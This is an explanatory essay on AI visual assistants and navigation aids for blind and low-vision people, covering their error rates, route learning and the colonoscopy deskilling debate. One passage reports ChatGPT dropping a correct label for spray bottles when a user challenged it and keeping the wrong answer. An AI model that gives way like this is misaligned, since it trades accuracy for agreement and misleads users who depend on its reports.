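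Anyone who adjusts their judgement after hearing a description is in effect choosing a weight for it, even though nobody does this sum while walking. "The door is six metres ahead" doesn't include a typical error, so the listener has to assume one, and a fluent voice giving an exact number makes the error seem small. If the user assumes half a metre, the formula gives the AI a weight of 0.8 and puts the door at 5.6 metres. The user then expects this estimate to be wrong by about 45 centimetres, but its typical error is actually 1.61 metres.

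Delay breaks one of the rule's conditions, because it makes the AI's distances too long for someone walking forward. If the user has walked 3 metres since the camera took the picture, the AI's estimate of 6 metres should be reduced to 3, which lowers the combined estimate from 4.4 metres to 3.8. The rule also doesn't help when one of the estimates is for the wrong object. With these typical errors, a gap of 2 metres between the two estimates is ordinary. A gap of 8 metres suggests that the assistant has picked out another door or invented one, and the user should check instead of averaging.

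There is some evidence that people give AI descriptions too much weight. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites a study of blind and low-vision people using a recognition system. When they believed its output, they were almost as certain about the wrong answers as about the right ones. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 experienced users for two weeks as they used an app based on GPT-4o. They rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average, although it answered 22.2 per cent of their questions wrongly and declined to answer another 10.8 per cent.

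Users had some reason for that trust. The app's first description of each photo scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, and most of the problems came in its answers to follow-up questions. Users may have judged the app by its descriptions and then trusted its less reliable answers just as much. In an earlier study by the same group, people who used a less accurate captioning system were much more sceptical, so users do notice quality. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes, but users may find rarer mistakes harder to catch.

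### How blind people catch the errors

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people who used camera apps daily or weekly. Many checked the results by touch or sound. One person's app identified an item as possibly an ice pop or ice cream bar, but they could feel from the wrapping that it was a pack of corn on the cob. Another could tell from the fabric that a shirt the app described as light blue was the lavender one. A third shook tins to tell beans from corn.

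Others relied on memory. When Be My AI listed brands of drink in a bar, a regular customer knew that the bar didn't sell them. One participant used the app to read the extension number on their work phone, then called it to check whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor instead.

Experienced users advised beginners to play with an app on familiar things, where a mistake does no harm. Beginners can learn the AI's typical error this way, but they have to do it separately for each task, since an app that reads letters well may be poor at judging distance. The participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) generally trusted AI less for locating things than for other tasks.

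Interviews only capture the errors that people noticed, so they cannot show how many got past these checks. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that when an app made a minor mistake, people often blamed their own camera work or the lighting. They are sometimes right, but someone who always blames the photo will never learn how unreliable the app is. A message that the picture was blurred or had cut off the label would help users tell a bad photo from an app error.

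Asking a second app does not reliably show whether the first one was right. When two apps described the same room for one of Alharbi's participants, one mentioned a clock and the other a hat. Apps that use the same underlying model can also make the same mistake, so agreement between two apps does not prove that a description is correct.

Challenging an assistant's description can make it less accurate. One participant in the test by Chang and colleagues held two spray bottles that ChatGPT correctly identified as ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, ChatGPT switched to peppermint citrus and kept that answer even when she asked what the label said. In another case, Be My AI described the white cane of one of Alharbi's participants as a hiking pole, and didn't change its answer when the user asked whether it might be a cane. Whether an assistant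 changes or repeats its answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the first answer was right. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation is a somewhat better test.

Alharbi's participants disagreed about whether apps should state a confidence level. One wanted a percentage so they would know when to find a human reader. Another objected that software can't measure its own accuracy without the original document to compare against. A badly calculated percentage could do the same harm as a confidently worded sentence. Apps could instead let users explore the image themselves. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an experiment in which blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image in layers by touch than when they only heard a caption.

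### Live video in unfamiliar places

Chang and colleagues gave eight people, six of them blind and two with low vision, nine tasks with ChatGPT's live video. In four they had to identify or compare objects, and in the other five, find things or work out where they were. ChatGPT did well when a still object was in clear view. For example, it picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa and helped one man tilt a bar to reduce the glare.

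The assistant did much worse when people moved. The researchers did not calculate an error rate, but they judged most of its directions to be inaccurate or unclear, and all eight participants raised the same problem. It directed one woman to a staircase behind her that did not exist. It also agreed to alert users when something came into view, but then did not. One participant had to ask eighteen times whether it could see an umbrella. It often asked blind users to read a label or look for a sign themselves.

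The AI's descriptions helped people most when they combined them with their own skills. In corridors, cane users seldom asked about obstacles the cane would find, and asked about lifts and signs instead. A woman with some sight couldn't see the glass doors she was looking for, so ChatGPT directed her towards a bright area. She walked towards the light while listening for people coming in, and found the entrance.

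OpenAI released this version in December 2024, and later systems have fixed some of its faults. Zhao and colleagues built a live assistant that restates the user's goal before each answer, keeps its answers short and sorts its observations by confidence. It states the most certain ones plainly, hedges less certain ones if they are important, and drops the rest. Nine blind and low-vision people took 91.7 seconds per task with it, compared with 116.7 with Doubao, and needed fewer exchanges, but they did not succeed more often. Because the assistant drops uncertain observations, it will not mention a possible obstacle that the model rates as very unlikely.

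### Guiding a search instead of describing a scene

Even a correct description, such as "the cup is on the table", leaves the user to work out how to reach the cup. Other systems continuously guide the user towards an object the AI has located, and the user does the searching.

*Touvigation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a phone worn on the chest. A large AI model takes about three seconds to confirm the right object. The phone then stores the object's position in a three-dimensional map of the room and updates its guidance about ten times a second, even when the object is out of view. It gives directions as clock positions and distances in the user's own steps. Within arm's reach, it switches to palm widths and describes how the object should feel.

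Twelve blind people looked for a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms, with four attempts each using Touvigation, Doubao or no assistant. Each attempt had a limit of 240 seconds.

| | Touvigation | Doubao | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup found | 48 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Chose the wrong object | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average time, counting failures as 240 s | 78 s | 170 s | 106 s |
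| Average time, successful attempts only | 78 s | 123 s | 82 s |

People without an assistant did better than people with Doubao, but those without one had received a hint such as "on a table", so the result does not show that Doubao is worse than having no assistant. The people without an assistant also walked about twice as fast as people with either assistant because they didn't stop for instructions, though some then lost time feeling around near the cup.

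When people succeeded without help, they took about as long as they did with Touvigation. The system mainly helped by preventing failed searches. Participants also found it less mentally demanding than searching alone. They said the description of the cup's material and shape let them confirm by hand that they had the right one, so they could check the AI's answer themselves. Wang and colleagues tested their own system with only one target object, so it may work less well with objects that are harder to recognise.

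Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting the Blind to Reach Daily Objects Using Smart Glasses*, guided people with tones instead of words. The wearer scans the room by turning their head, and the tones indicate whether the object is to the left or right and higher or lower. Using the tones, five blindfolded people took an average of 53 seconds to reach objects such as a red bottle or an empty chair, compared with 126 seconds using the Ray-Ban Meta glasses' built-in AI. This suggests that spoken descriptions are a slow way to guide someone to an object, but it doesn't show how the tones compare with a blind person's own way of searching. One blind person also used the glasses successfully to shop for groceries.

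Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues use vibration to guide the search, to avoid masking other sounds, and use speech only for reading text and answering questions. The 28 visually impaired people who tried their app were largely satisfied, but a satisfaction survey can't show whether vibration left them more aware of their surroundings.

### Guide dogs and robot dogs

A guide dog leads a traveller without describing the surroundings. It looks for a clear path, goes around obstacles and stops at crossings, and the traveller feels its movements as they walk. Zandi and colleagues summarise a study in which Due filmed blind people walking in a street environment with either a guide dog or a robot dog that a person controlled remotely. Both helped people get around, but they contributed different abilities to sense and act on the surroundings. Due concluded that in both cases the traveller and the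 guide navigated together.

If so, a robot that avoids every obstacle could still be a poor guide when its user can't tell what it is reacting to or correct it. The study provides little evidence about how well a robot could manage alone, because a human operator did the robot's perceiving. One practical reason to develop guide robots is the cost of guide dogs, which one major school puts at about 60,000 dollars each for breeding, raising and training. The robots are still rare, making up 7.3 per cent of the systems in a review that Zandi and colleagues cite.

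### Print, signs and colours

The case for AI descriptions is strongest where the surroundings offer no natural cue. A visually impaired person can't read a sign or identify a shop with a cane or a guide dog. Of the 15 visually impaired people whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed, 13 had trouble with the last few metres of a journey. One said her navigation app announces that she has arrived, but there are 20 shops there and she doesn't know which is the right one. An AI that read out the shop signs would solve this problem without weakening her other skills.

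When a user has no estimate of their own, s_user is effectively infinite and the AI's weight in the formula is 1. The user can then only accept the answer, look for another source or go without an answer. Errors in text are therefore a particular concern. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 34.6 per cent of follow-up answers about text and graphics contained at least one invented detail. Many of these details were hard to notice, such as a wrong address or a medicine dose of 200 milligrams instead of 100.

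Users can catch some misreadings from context. One of Alharbi's participants automatically corrects web addresses that end in "dot corn" to "dot com". But another participant's app read "10/01" on a work document as 1 October instead of 10 January, and nothing about the result sounded wrong. The shape of packaging can also make reading less reliable. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which two older reading aids recognised every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13 per cent of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

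How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Someone who misidentifies a shop can go in and ask. For medicine labels and medical reports, participants in *Say It My Way* preferred to have a sighted person confirm the text or to compare several AI tools. The app by Zheng and colleagues announces where a traffic light is but not whether it is red or green, so the user still decides when to cross.

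## Turn-by-turn directions and knowledge of the route

An app may let its user decide when to cross a street but still choose the route and announce every turn. Someone who follows it can arrive without learning the route, and years of this might weaken their ability to learn routes. The evidence that people learn less about the routes they follow this way is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting decline in ability.

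### Following instructions, knowing a route and knowing an area

A person can follow "turn left in 50 metres" without knowing the area. Route knowledge is a remembered sequence of turns and landmarks. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, which reports tests of an audio-haptic map (one read by sound and touch), describes a blind participant who wrote routes down as strings of turns, such as "3L 2R 3L". Map-like knowledge, also called survey knowledge or a cognitive map, is knowing where places are relative to one another. It lets a person work out a detour or shortcut they have never walked.

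Someone can know two routes well without having this kind of knowledge. A blind woman in the same tests knew the routes from her home to an accessibility centre and to a pharmacy, which she believed was in another town. She travelled between them by going home first. The map showed her that they were five minutes' walk apart.

### The decisions an app takes over

Before satellite navigation, people going somewhere new had to consult a map, plan a route and memorise parts of it, according to Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory*. On the way, they chose a direction at each junction and kept track of where they were. With turn-by-turn directions, they enter a destination and follow the instructions. Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rethinking GPS navigation* that people acquire map-like knowledge mainly by choosing their own way.

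Brain imaging fits this argument. In an experiment by Javadi and colleagues, people moved through a filmed city. The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for spatial memory, was less active when they were told where to turn than when they chose for themselves. This shows that they used the hippocampus less while following directions, but it doesn't show that the hippocampus was harmed.

Turn-by-turn directions take over a smaller share of the work for a blind traveller than for a sighted one. Blind travellers still have to cross each street without the app's help, so they keep practising that skill. But failing to learn the layout may be a bigger problem for them, because they depend more on memory. A sighted person who has learned nothing about the route can still look for a landmark such as a church tower.

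### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined results from 18 of them. A correlation of −1 between GPS use and navigation ability would mean that ability fell in a perfectly straight line as use rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Ability | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
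|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

These correlations are small. Squared, they imply that GPS use accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's knowledge of the environment and 6 per cent of the variation in their sense of direction. Most of the wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, and six out of eight found that it helped.

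The figure for knowledge of the environment combines two kinds of studies with different results. All five studies that related people's knowledge to how much they used or looked at navigation aids found that those who did so more knew less. Of the six experiments that compared people with and without GPS, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more, and two found no difference. Neither result in favour of GPS is strong, because one experiment let people keep the GPS during the test and the other found an advantage only in the number of paths people drew.

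Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes, and those using GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and drawing the route than people walking without an aid. However, the people without an aid had already walked each route once with a guide, so they may have learned more just from walking it twice. An experiment by Münzer and colleagues shows the trade-off more clearly. People following GPS directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but learned less about the layout.

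Miola and colleagues judged that 69 per cent of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. They also excluded studies of people with "pathological or atypical conditions", so their averages are a poor guide to what happens to blind travellers.

### Do poor navigators simply use GPS more?

People who find it hard to learn a layout have good reason to use GPS, and this alone could produce the negative correlations. Anxiety could also produce them. According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend more on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore, and someone who seldom explores gets little practice with or without an app. However, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, found no association between reliance on GPS and performance in a navigation game.

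Testing the same people twice helps distinguish those whose navigation has declined from those who were always poor navigators. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and retested 13 of them about three years later. They estimated each person's hours of GPS use from detailed interviews.

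In one test, people explored a virtual maze surrounded by trees, boulders and mountains, with eight paths leading out from the centre. They collected objects from four of the paths, then had to find the rest without repeating a path, and finally drew a map. In another test, they learned which of two neighbouring paths held an object, and later had to choose when the same paths appeared in new pairs. Someone who had learned where the path lay among the landmarks could still choose correctly, but someone who had learned "when I see the pyramids, go left" would tend to go wrong.

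At the first session, people with more lifetime hours of GPS use drew slightly worse maps (a correlation of −0.22). Over the next three years, people who used GPS more tended to decline more steeply in map drawing (−0.52) and in their performance on the second attempt at the new pairs (−0.68).

The decline could still have come first, because a person whose spatial memory is getting worse may turn to GPS more often. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, since people who used GPS more did not rate their sense of direction lower. But those ratings did not predict how well people did in the eight-path maze, so they are a poor check on actual ability. With only 13 people, the correlation between GPS hours and the change in ratings could have been anything from −0.92 to 0.98. Dahmani and Bohbot also tested 22 relationships over time, found seven statistically significant, and warn against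 strong conclusions.

A more direct test is to give people GPS and see what changes. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, had 17 people use GPS in smart glasses for three months, while 16 others navigated on foot without it. Both groups took a test in a virtual city before and after. In this withdrawal test, the researchers found no significant effect of GPS use on how directly people walked or how accurately they pointed when the virtual map was off.

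However, device logs confirmed that the glasses wearers averaged only 15 hours of walking or cycling with the glasses on and the GPS running. The researchers also assigned people to groups according to their readiness to wear the glasses, not at random. Connections between the hippocampus and some other brain regions weakened in the glasses group, but the researchers tested so many connections in this exploratory analysis that chance alone would produce a few such changes. Three months of light use apparently does little harm, but the experiment does not show what ten years of daily use would do.

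### A beacon instead of directions

Microsoft designed Soundscape, an app it has since discontinued, to help blind and low-vision people learn about their surroundings. The user wore headphones and heard a continuous sound that seemed to come from the direction of the destination. The app used the phone's sensors to adjust the sound as the user turned. The basic sound was a clip-clop, with a high "ting" added when the user faced within 22.5 degrees of the destination. The user chose which streets to take. The full app also announced nearby places and junctions.

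Clemenson and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, sent 53 sighted employees and interns to find five places on the company's campus, a walk of about 2.3 kilometres. They randomly assigned each participant either the beacon without announcements or spoken turn-by-turn directions. Afterwards, participants pointed to the five places from the starting point and from a new spot, and marked them on an unlabelled map. The table gives their average errors. Newcomers had been on the campus for less than three weeks, and experienced employees for at least six months.

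| Task | Newcomers, directions | Newcomers, beacon | Experienced, directions | Experienced, beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Marking places on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

Before the walk, all four groups had pointing errors of about 50 degrees. After it, newcomers who had used the beacon knew where the places were about as well as the experienced employees did. The beacon users had walked no further than the newcomers with directions.

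The researchers chose who used which aid, so poor navigators could not select the turn-by-turn directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the form of guidance affects what people learn about a place. It cannot show whether anyone's general ability declined. No group walked without guidance, and the groups were smaller than the researchers wanted.

The benefit may also not have come from making decisions. The beacon continuously indicated the direction of each destination, which is very close to what people had to show in the pointing test. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Gardony and colleagues in which an aid gave people the distance and direction of their target but left them to choose their own way. The aid still impaired their spatial memory, apparently by dividing their attention. Leaving decisions to travellers may therefore not be enough to protect their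 spatial memory if the aid takes too much of their attention.

### Beacons for blind travellers

Clemenson and colleagues point out that their participants probably still navigated mainly by sight. If a beacon points through a building, a sighted walker can see which path leads around it. A blind walker has to find that path by cane, hearing or memory, which could teach them a great deal about the area or get them lost. A continuous sound can also mask traffic noise. The designers tried to keep the beacon unobtrusive, but the experiment avoided roads for safety, so it did not test whether walkers could still hear traffic.

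Beacons also become less accurate near the destination. Suppose GPS places the user 5 metres to one side of their true position. The beacon's direction is wrong by only about 3 degrees from 100 metres away, but by 27 degrees from 10 metres away, so the "ting" stops when the user faces the right door. *NaviNote* (2026) considered VoiceVista, an independent successor to Soundscape, for a comparison in a London square, but judged its beacons too imprecise for the last few metres.

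A little evidence from blind children suggests that a fixed sound can help. *Spatial Knowledge via Auditory Information for Blind Individuals* reports that blind and sighted children who had learned the positions of four landmarks in a room did better on paths they had not walked before if a metronome ticked at the starting point. The metronome stayed in one place, so it could serve as a landmark for the whole room, whereas a beacon moves to each new destination. The experiment could not separate what the children had learned with the sound from the help it gave them during the test.

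### Landmarks in the instructions

An instruction like "Turn left at the fountain" leaves fewer decisions to the walker than a beacon does, but it gives them a landmark to notice and remember. *Navig-AI-tion* tested an AI system that adds landmarks like this to walking directions. In one version, a sound also indicated the direction of the next turn whenever the walker faced more than 25 degrees away from it. The 12 participants, all sighted, strayed from the route less with this version than with landmark instructions alone or Google Maps' spoken directions, but they were no better at pointing to places they had passed.

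The sound pointed to the next turn rather than the destination, which may explain why this system did not produce the gain that Clemenson and colleagues found. The landmarks were not always useful either, since "the tree on your right" is hard to pick out among the other trees in a park.

Using a navigation aid does not prevent lasting learning. *Lost or lasting?* reports a study that tested people two years after they took a single walk with a mobile map that highlighted landmarks. Their knowledge had declined, but they still scored better than chance on several measures. People who relied more on GPS remembered distances less well, but the rest of their knowledge had not declined more than other people's.

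A blind traveller needs landmarks they can hear, feel or smell. *Cognitive landmark research beyond visual cues using GIScience* argues that people can remember sounds and smells as landmarks and that mapmakers can record them for use in route descriptions. An instruction such as "Turn left where the pavement starts to slope" would direct a blind traveller's attention to a natural cue they could use again without the app. None of these experiments tested such instructions with blind people.

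### Maps studied before the trip

Studying a map at home leaves the traveller's ears free on the street, and the best evidence from blind people concerns this method. In *Cognitive Mapping Without Vision* (2020), Giudice, Guenther and colleagues asked eight blind or visually impaired people to learn two floors of a university building, with up to ten minutes for each floor's map. Participants learned one floor from a tablet that vibrated and spoke as a finger crossed the corridors on the screen, and the other from a raised map laid over the same kind of screen. They then walked the real corridors from memory, looking for the places where the map had shown three objects.

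Participants found 75 per cent of the targets after using the vibrating map and 78 per cent after using the raised one. When they succeeded, they took the most efficient route 67 per cent of the time with the vibrating map and 79 per cent with the raised one. Nobody had given them a route, so they must have worked it out from what they knew of the layout. However, an experimenter described each junction as they reached it, which made the walk easier than a normal trip. The vibrating map took nearly twice as long to learn as the raised one.

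Giudice and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind adults who studied a tactile map learned both the route and the layout much better than those who only walked the area. The later experiment did not compare maps with learning on foot.

The audio-haptic map in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* uses an ordinary laptop trackpad. Each point on the pad always stands for the same point on the ground. A hum grows louder as the finger nears a place, and when the finger reaches it, the pad vibrates and the computer speaks its name. The user can also ask an AI about the place and check some of its answers by touch. One woman, told that a market lay to the east, moved her finger east until she found it.

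Fourteen blind and low-vision people each explored a map of a place that interested them. Seven mentioned places they had not thought to ask about. One worked at the centre on his map but had known of only about five to ten of the 55 places shown around it. Four planned to add a stop to an existing trip or make a new trip.

Their memories were quite rough. Away from the pad, nobody gave a distance in feet or a precise outline. The researchers also did not follow anyone on a later walk or test how long the knowledge lasted, so the study shows that people can discover and correct things with the map, but not that they travel better afterwards.

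### Trips people would not otherwise make

A blind person who makes a trip only because an app gives directions still practises crossing roads, using the cane and recognising sounds, and may also learn something about the route. If people learned only a third as much about a route from a guided walk as from an unguided one, someone who made more than three times as many trips with guidance would still learn more. Nobody knows the real ratio. The experiments could not measure the benefit of extra trips because each group took the same number of walks.

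Clemenson and colleagues criticize turn-by-turn directions but acknowledge that navigation apps let people explore more places. The apps can also lead people to places they couldn't safely return from without them. Clemenson and colleagues cite anthropological work on young Inuit hunters in northern Canada, who had more serious accidents after GPS replaced traditional ways of finding a route.

A blind traveller whose phone battery runs out in an unfamiliar district could be in similar trouble, but people who use directions can still study a map first. One user of the audio-haptic map wanted to learn the surroundings from it and then follow Google or Apple Maps on the street. Another had already found a restaurant and a hardware shop she could go to if she missed the bus stop.

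## Performance after the assistance is taken away

People who had worn GPS glasses for three months navigated about as well as others once the map was turned off. But in the best-known medical study of this kind, experienced Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI on some days found adenomas in fewer patients on days without it than they had before AI was introduced. It is disputed whether they lost any skill, because people can do worse without help even when their skill is intact.

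### Why people may do worse on their own

Skilled perception weakens when people stop using it. They become slower to recall what to look or listen for, and they lose the feedback that kept their judgement accurate. A cane user who misjudges a kerb stumbles slightly and adjusts, but if a device announces every kerb in time, the user never finds out about the misjudgement. Skills practised for decades usually fade slowly, though, and come back faster than they took to learn.

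Lower effort can make performance fall within minutes. An endoscopist who has come to expect a box around every polyp may search less hard when there are none, even though they could still search as well as ever. Assistance can also change habits. A traveller whose device warns of posts might start to sweep the cane in a narrower arc and keep doing so after the battery dies. Performance may also fall because the cases are different, for example if the latest patients have fewer polyps to find.

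| Explanation | When a fall should appear | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | Gradually, over months or years | Regular practice without the device |
| Lower effort | Within minutes or days | A reason to try harder |
| Changed habits | Within days or weeks | Noticing the habit and correcting it |
| Different cases | When the cases change, even for people who never used the device | A comparison of similar cases |

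The explanations can also run into one another. A doctor who makes little effort for long enough is no longer practising.

### What the Polish study measured

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates go with better prevention of bowel cancer, so hospitals use the figure to judge quality. It is a coarse measure, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses four others in the same patient scores as well as a doctor who finds all five. It also depends on who the patients are:

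detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

Suppose 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds at least one adenoma in 71 per cent of those patients. The detection rate is then 28.4 per cent. It would fall to 22.4 per cent if the doctor succeeded with only 56 per cent of those patients, or if the doctor's skill stayed the same but only 31.5 per cent of patients had an adenoma.

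*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at four Polish centres, the share of colonoscopies done without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI was introduced. The centres introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place so that doctors could get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

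| | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The middle column shows how the doctors performed on days without the AI, during a period when they still used it on other days. They never stopped using it altogether during the study.

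### How certain the six-point fall is

The unadjusted difference is 28.43 − 22.38, or 6.05 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much chance alone would make it vary, comes from the two rates (p₁ and p₂) and the two numbers of patients (n₁ and n₂):

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648) = 0.0229

The standard error of the difference is 2.29 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, to either side of the difference, so the fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

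This calculation treats the 1,443 patients as independent, but only 19 doctors examined them. If a doctor who saw many patients was tired or rushed that winter, the results for dozens of patients changed together. The interval should be wider, mainly because doctors may have changed by different amounts between the two periods. Lasting differences between doctors matter less, because the same 19 worked in both.

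A common correction multiplies the square of the standard error by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is the number of patients per doctor in each period, about 38 on average, and r, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar one doctor's results within a period are, beyond what that doctor's usual rate would explain. Nobody has published r for these doctors, so the values in the table are only examples.

| r | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall |
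|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points | 1.6 to 10.5 points |
| 0.01 | 2.7 points | 0.8 to 11.3 points |
| 0.02 | 3.0 points | 0.1 to 12.0 points |
| 0.05 | 3.9 points | −1.5 to 13.6 points |

Even a slight likeness makes the evidence much weaker, and at 0.05 the interval includes no change at all.

Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a model that allows each doctor a different usual rate and adjusts for the patient's age and sex. The odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. That ratio implies a fall from 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent, so the decline remains after these adjustments. But a model of this kind normally assumes that AI changed every doctor's odds by the same proportion.

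The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. It is hard to see why AI would harm women's skill five times as much as men's. A few doctors with unusually high rates in the autumn may account for much of the overall drop.

The four centres show a similar pattern. The rates after AI in this table follow from the published totals.

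| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a rate that was high partly by chance moves back towards normal. That would explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the four centres' combined rate had also been high by chance that autumn.

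Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate might vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small dataset. He is right about individual doctors, since one whose underlying rate stays at 25 per cent and who does 40 colonoscopies in each period would typically see a change of about 10 points in the measured rate. Pooling 19 doctors averages out much of this variation, so his objection applies more to conclusions about one doctor than to the study as a whole.

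### Different patients and missing times

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks into the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas much more often in older patients, in 35.6 per cent of those aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones.

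Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it grouped a 61-year-old with an 85-year-old. The researchers also did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remain after the adjustment. She adds that the paper does not make clear whether the trial randomly assigned all the later unaided patients to that group.

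With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Both later rates would be lower if the winter patients had fewer adenomas, but deskilling would produce the same pattern if the software only partly made up for a weaker search. The 2.9-point gap between patients examined with the AI on and those examined with it off is also small enough to be chance, so these figures are not enough to show which explanation is right.

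The researchers also had no withdrawal times, which measure how long each doctor spent drawing the tube back and searching. A doctor who hurries will miss adenomas without having lost the ability to recognise them. Shorter times would have pointed to a change of habit or a heavier workload, while unchanged times would have pointed to a change in attention or recognition.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of human and AI abilities, also find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the study's secondary outcomes, because neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas declined significantly. The figure for all adenomas only weakly supports this objection. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, a drop of a fifth, which matches the drop in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number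 of adenomas varies so much between patients.

Advanced adenomas are better evidence. Doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, so there is no sign of a decline. But these rates are based on only about 50 and 40 adenomas, and advanced ones tend to be larger and easier to see. A doctor who searched a little less carefully would miss small ones first. The harm to patients would then be smaller than it appears from the headline result, but the doctor would still be searching less carefully.

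Budzyń and colleagues chose a short study window because experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. But the study compares autumn with winter, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations for the fall in detection. A comparison with doctors at similar centres without AI could have shown whether detection fell there too that winter.

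Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years, especially as the doctors still did 47 per cent of the later colonoscopies without AI. If the fall is real, lost practice is therefore an unlikely cause, and lower effort fits the timing better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when deciding without AI. A gaze that had narrowed during AI use may also have stayed narrow on other days. Bhuta compares it to how a driver may pay less attention in a car that can drive itself.

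### The authors' replies

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a fall in the detection rate in several centres and among most of the endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". In the paper, they and their colleagues argue that the later group had more men and more sedated patients, both of which should have raised the rate. The argument is sound for men but weaker for sedation, which made no clear difference in their own data.

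They were more cautious when they replied to letters in the journal in December 2025, calling the study hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to test whether the effect is real. One of the letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, but is less gloomy. It suggests that doctors with reliable AI may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each polyp. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. If the Polish doctors had reallocated their effort this way, one would hope for better results on AI days than before, but these did not appear.

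In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov brought up sessile serrated lesions, which the study left out of its detection rate. The study team agreed that any deskilling might be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this yet.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. These trials compare colonoscopy with and without AI, and often the same doctors do both. If using AI makes those doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy, the gap between the two results overstates how much AI helps. In the Polish data, the detection rate after AI was introduced was 22.4 per cent without it and 25.3 per cent with it, but both were lower than the rate before its introduction.

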